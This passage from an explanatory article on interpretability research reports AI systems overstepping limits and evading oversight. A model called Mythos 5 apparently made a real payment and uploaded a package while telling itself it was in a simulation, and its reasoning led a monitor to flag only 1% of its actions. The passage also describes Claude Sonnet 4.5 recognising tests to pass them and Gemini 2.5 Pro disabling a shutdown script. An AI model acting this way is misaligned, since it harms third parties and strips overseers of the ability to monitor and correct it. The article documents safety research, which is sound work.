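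During one such action, the model wrote that it was filling in a simulated payment page, while the readout was that it had just confirmed a real payment. The text around these readouts contained no doubts about the simulation, so the verbalizer was not simply repeating doubts from the text.

But the verbalizer may have supplied some of the doubts itself. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the incident on its own, they judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly interpreted the evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. The verbalizer is a retrained copy of the model and doesn't see the transcript, so it might recognise a page as real for the same reason the separate copies did, even if the model in the incident had not.

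Anthropic points out that the signs of rationalisation may also have an innocent explanation. A readout such as "building a justification for continuing" may just describe an answer in which the model argues that its actions are harmless. Answers from a second model in the incidents, an internal research model, give the finding somewhat more support. Anthropic asked this model whether it would go ahead if it knew that its target was real. In 210 answers it said that it would stop but then continued, and 10 of these contained stable signs of rationalisation. Anthropic found no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and did stop.

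Anthropic said the internal evidence on Mythos 5 was inconclusive by itself but weakly suggested that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal beliefs. It found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest. Anthropic trusted interpretability results less than written reasoning and follow-up answers, because researchers have less experience with interpretability.

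Both tools read representations, and neither could show whether an unstated doubt affected what Mythos 5 did. Anthropic got its causal evidence by editing the transcript and having the model continue. When the edit gave stronger evidence that the internet was real, just before the model committed to its plan, the share of continuations acknowledging that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which the model acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. What the model said about reality was evidently a poor guide to what it would do. Only an unmistakable message that the server was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of continuations.

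Mythos 5 also answered follow-up questions inconsistently. It acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators would not read, and 13% of the time otherwise. This could mean the model was holding back its concerns, although Anthropic regards the effect as small.

An attribution graph might have helped with the narrower question of why the model decided, in one action, that it was probably in a simulation. Earlier in that action, it had written that uploading to the real PyPI would be an attack and "not okay". The graph could show whether the decision came from evidence about the network or from the goal of finishing the task, much as the graph for Haiku's cosine showed that the answer started from the user's hint. But the transcript contains 1,881 actions, and investigators would first have to choose which tokens to trace.

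The model's reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, a language model that reviewed transcripts after the event. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because references to a simulation led it to conclude that no harm was being done. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Hiding the reasoning from monitors is not a general solution, though, since the monitor caught the incident involving the internal research model only because that model had noticed and described the harm.

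### Two teams change their priorities

Pressure to explain incidents like these has affected what interpretability researchers work on. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) write that this goal still seems far out of reach, and that the field's useful results have come from very incomplete understanding. The team now starts from a safety problem, chooses a measurable task on current models as a proxy for it, and tries the simplest methods first.

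The team's experience with sparse autoencoders contributed to the change. They spent much of 2024 on them and often judged progress by how accurately a few active features could rebuild an activation, but it was unclear what a smaller error meant for any practical use. They learned more by testing practical uses. For instance, they had expected probes on a few interpretable features to generalize better to new kinds of data, but found that they mostly did not. They still consider sparse autoencoders valuable for discovering things nobody thought to look for, and cite the auditing game with the hidden objective as a good test of understanding.

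The new approach was modelled on Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's measured rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, but it was recognising the tests and choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple edit.

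Sometimes the simplest way to investigate an incident is to read the model's written reasoning and change its prompt, without examining its internals. Nanda and colleagues investigated why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown did, the model always complied.

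A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways of describing how models think. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving more tractable. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such translations, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

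Lindsey gives two practical reasons for the urgency. The first is that models are doing more of their thinking without writing it down, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. The second is that investigations of real incidents often depend on knowing what a model was thinking when it acted, or which parts of its context drove a decision.

The second of those questions is about causes, so tracing still has a role. The stronger defence of full reverse-engineering is that nobody can predict which basic research will matter. One critic of DeepMind's change argued in the comments that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world, and that a demand for results within ten years would have held them back. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. Nanda and colleagues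 agree that part of the field should pursue basic science, and they don't rule out that reverse-engineering could succeed with more time. But they think too many researchers already prefer it because it is intellectually attractive.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to how the new approach measures success. Researchers compare interpretability methods with methods that only read or prompt a model and don't have the same overhead. The methods that survive are the ones that score well, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. The post argues that natural language autoencoders fail both because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced the explanation and because the verbalizer can invent the thoughts that a monitor is looking for.

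AuditBench supports part of this objection, since prompting tools beat every internal tool there and a strict comparison would have favoured dropping the internal tools. That result is also a reason to doubt that more understanding will be useful soon. The Mythos 5 investigation gives a more specific reason to continue. Anthropic could find signs of unstated doubt. To learn whether the model overrode that doubt to finish its task, researchers would need to trace the doubt through the computation that led to the upload, and current methods can't yet do this over such a long transcript.
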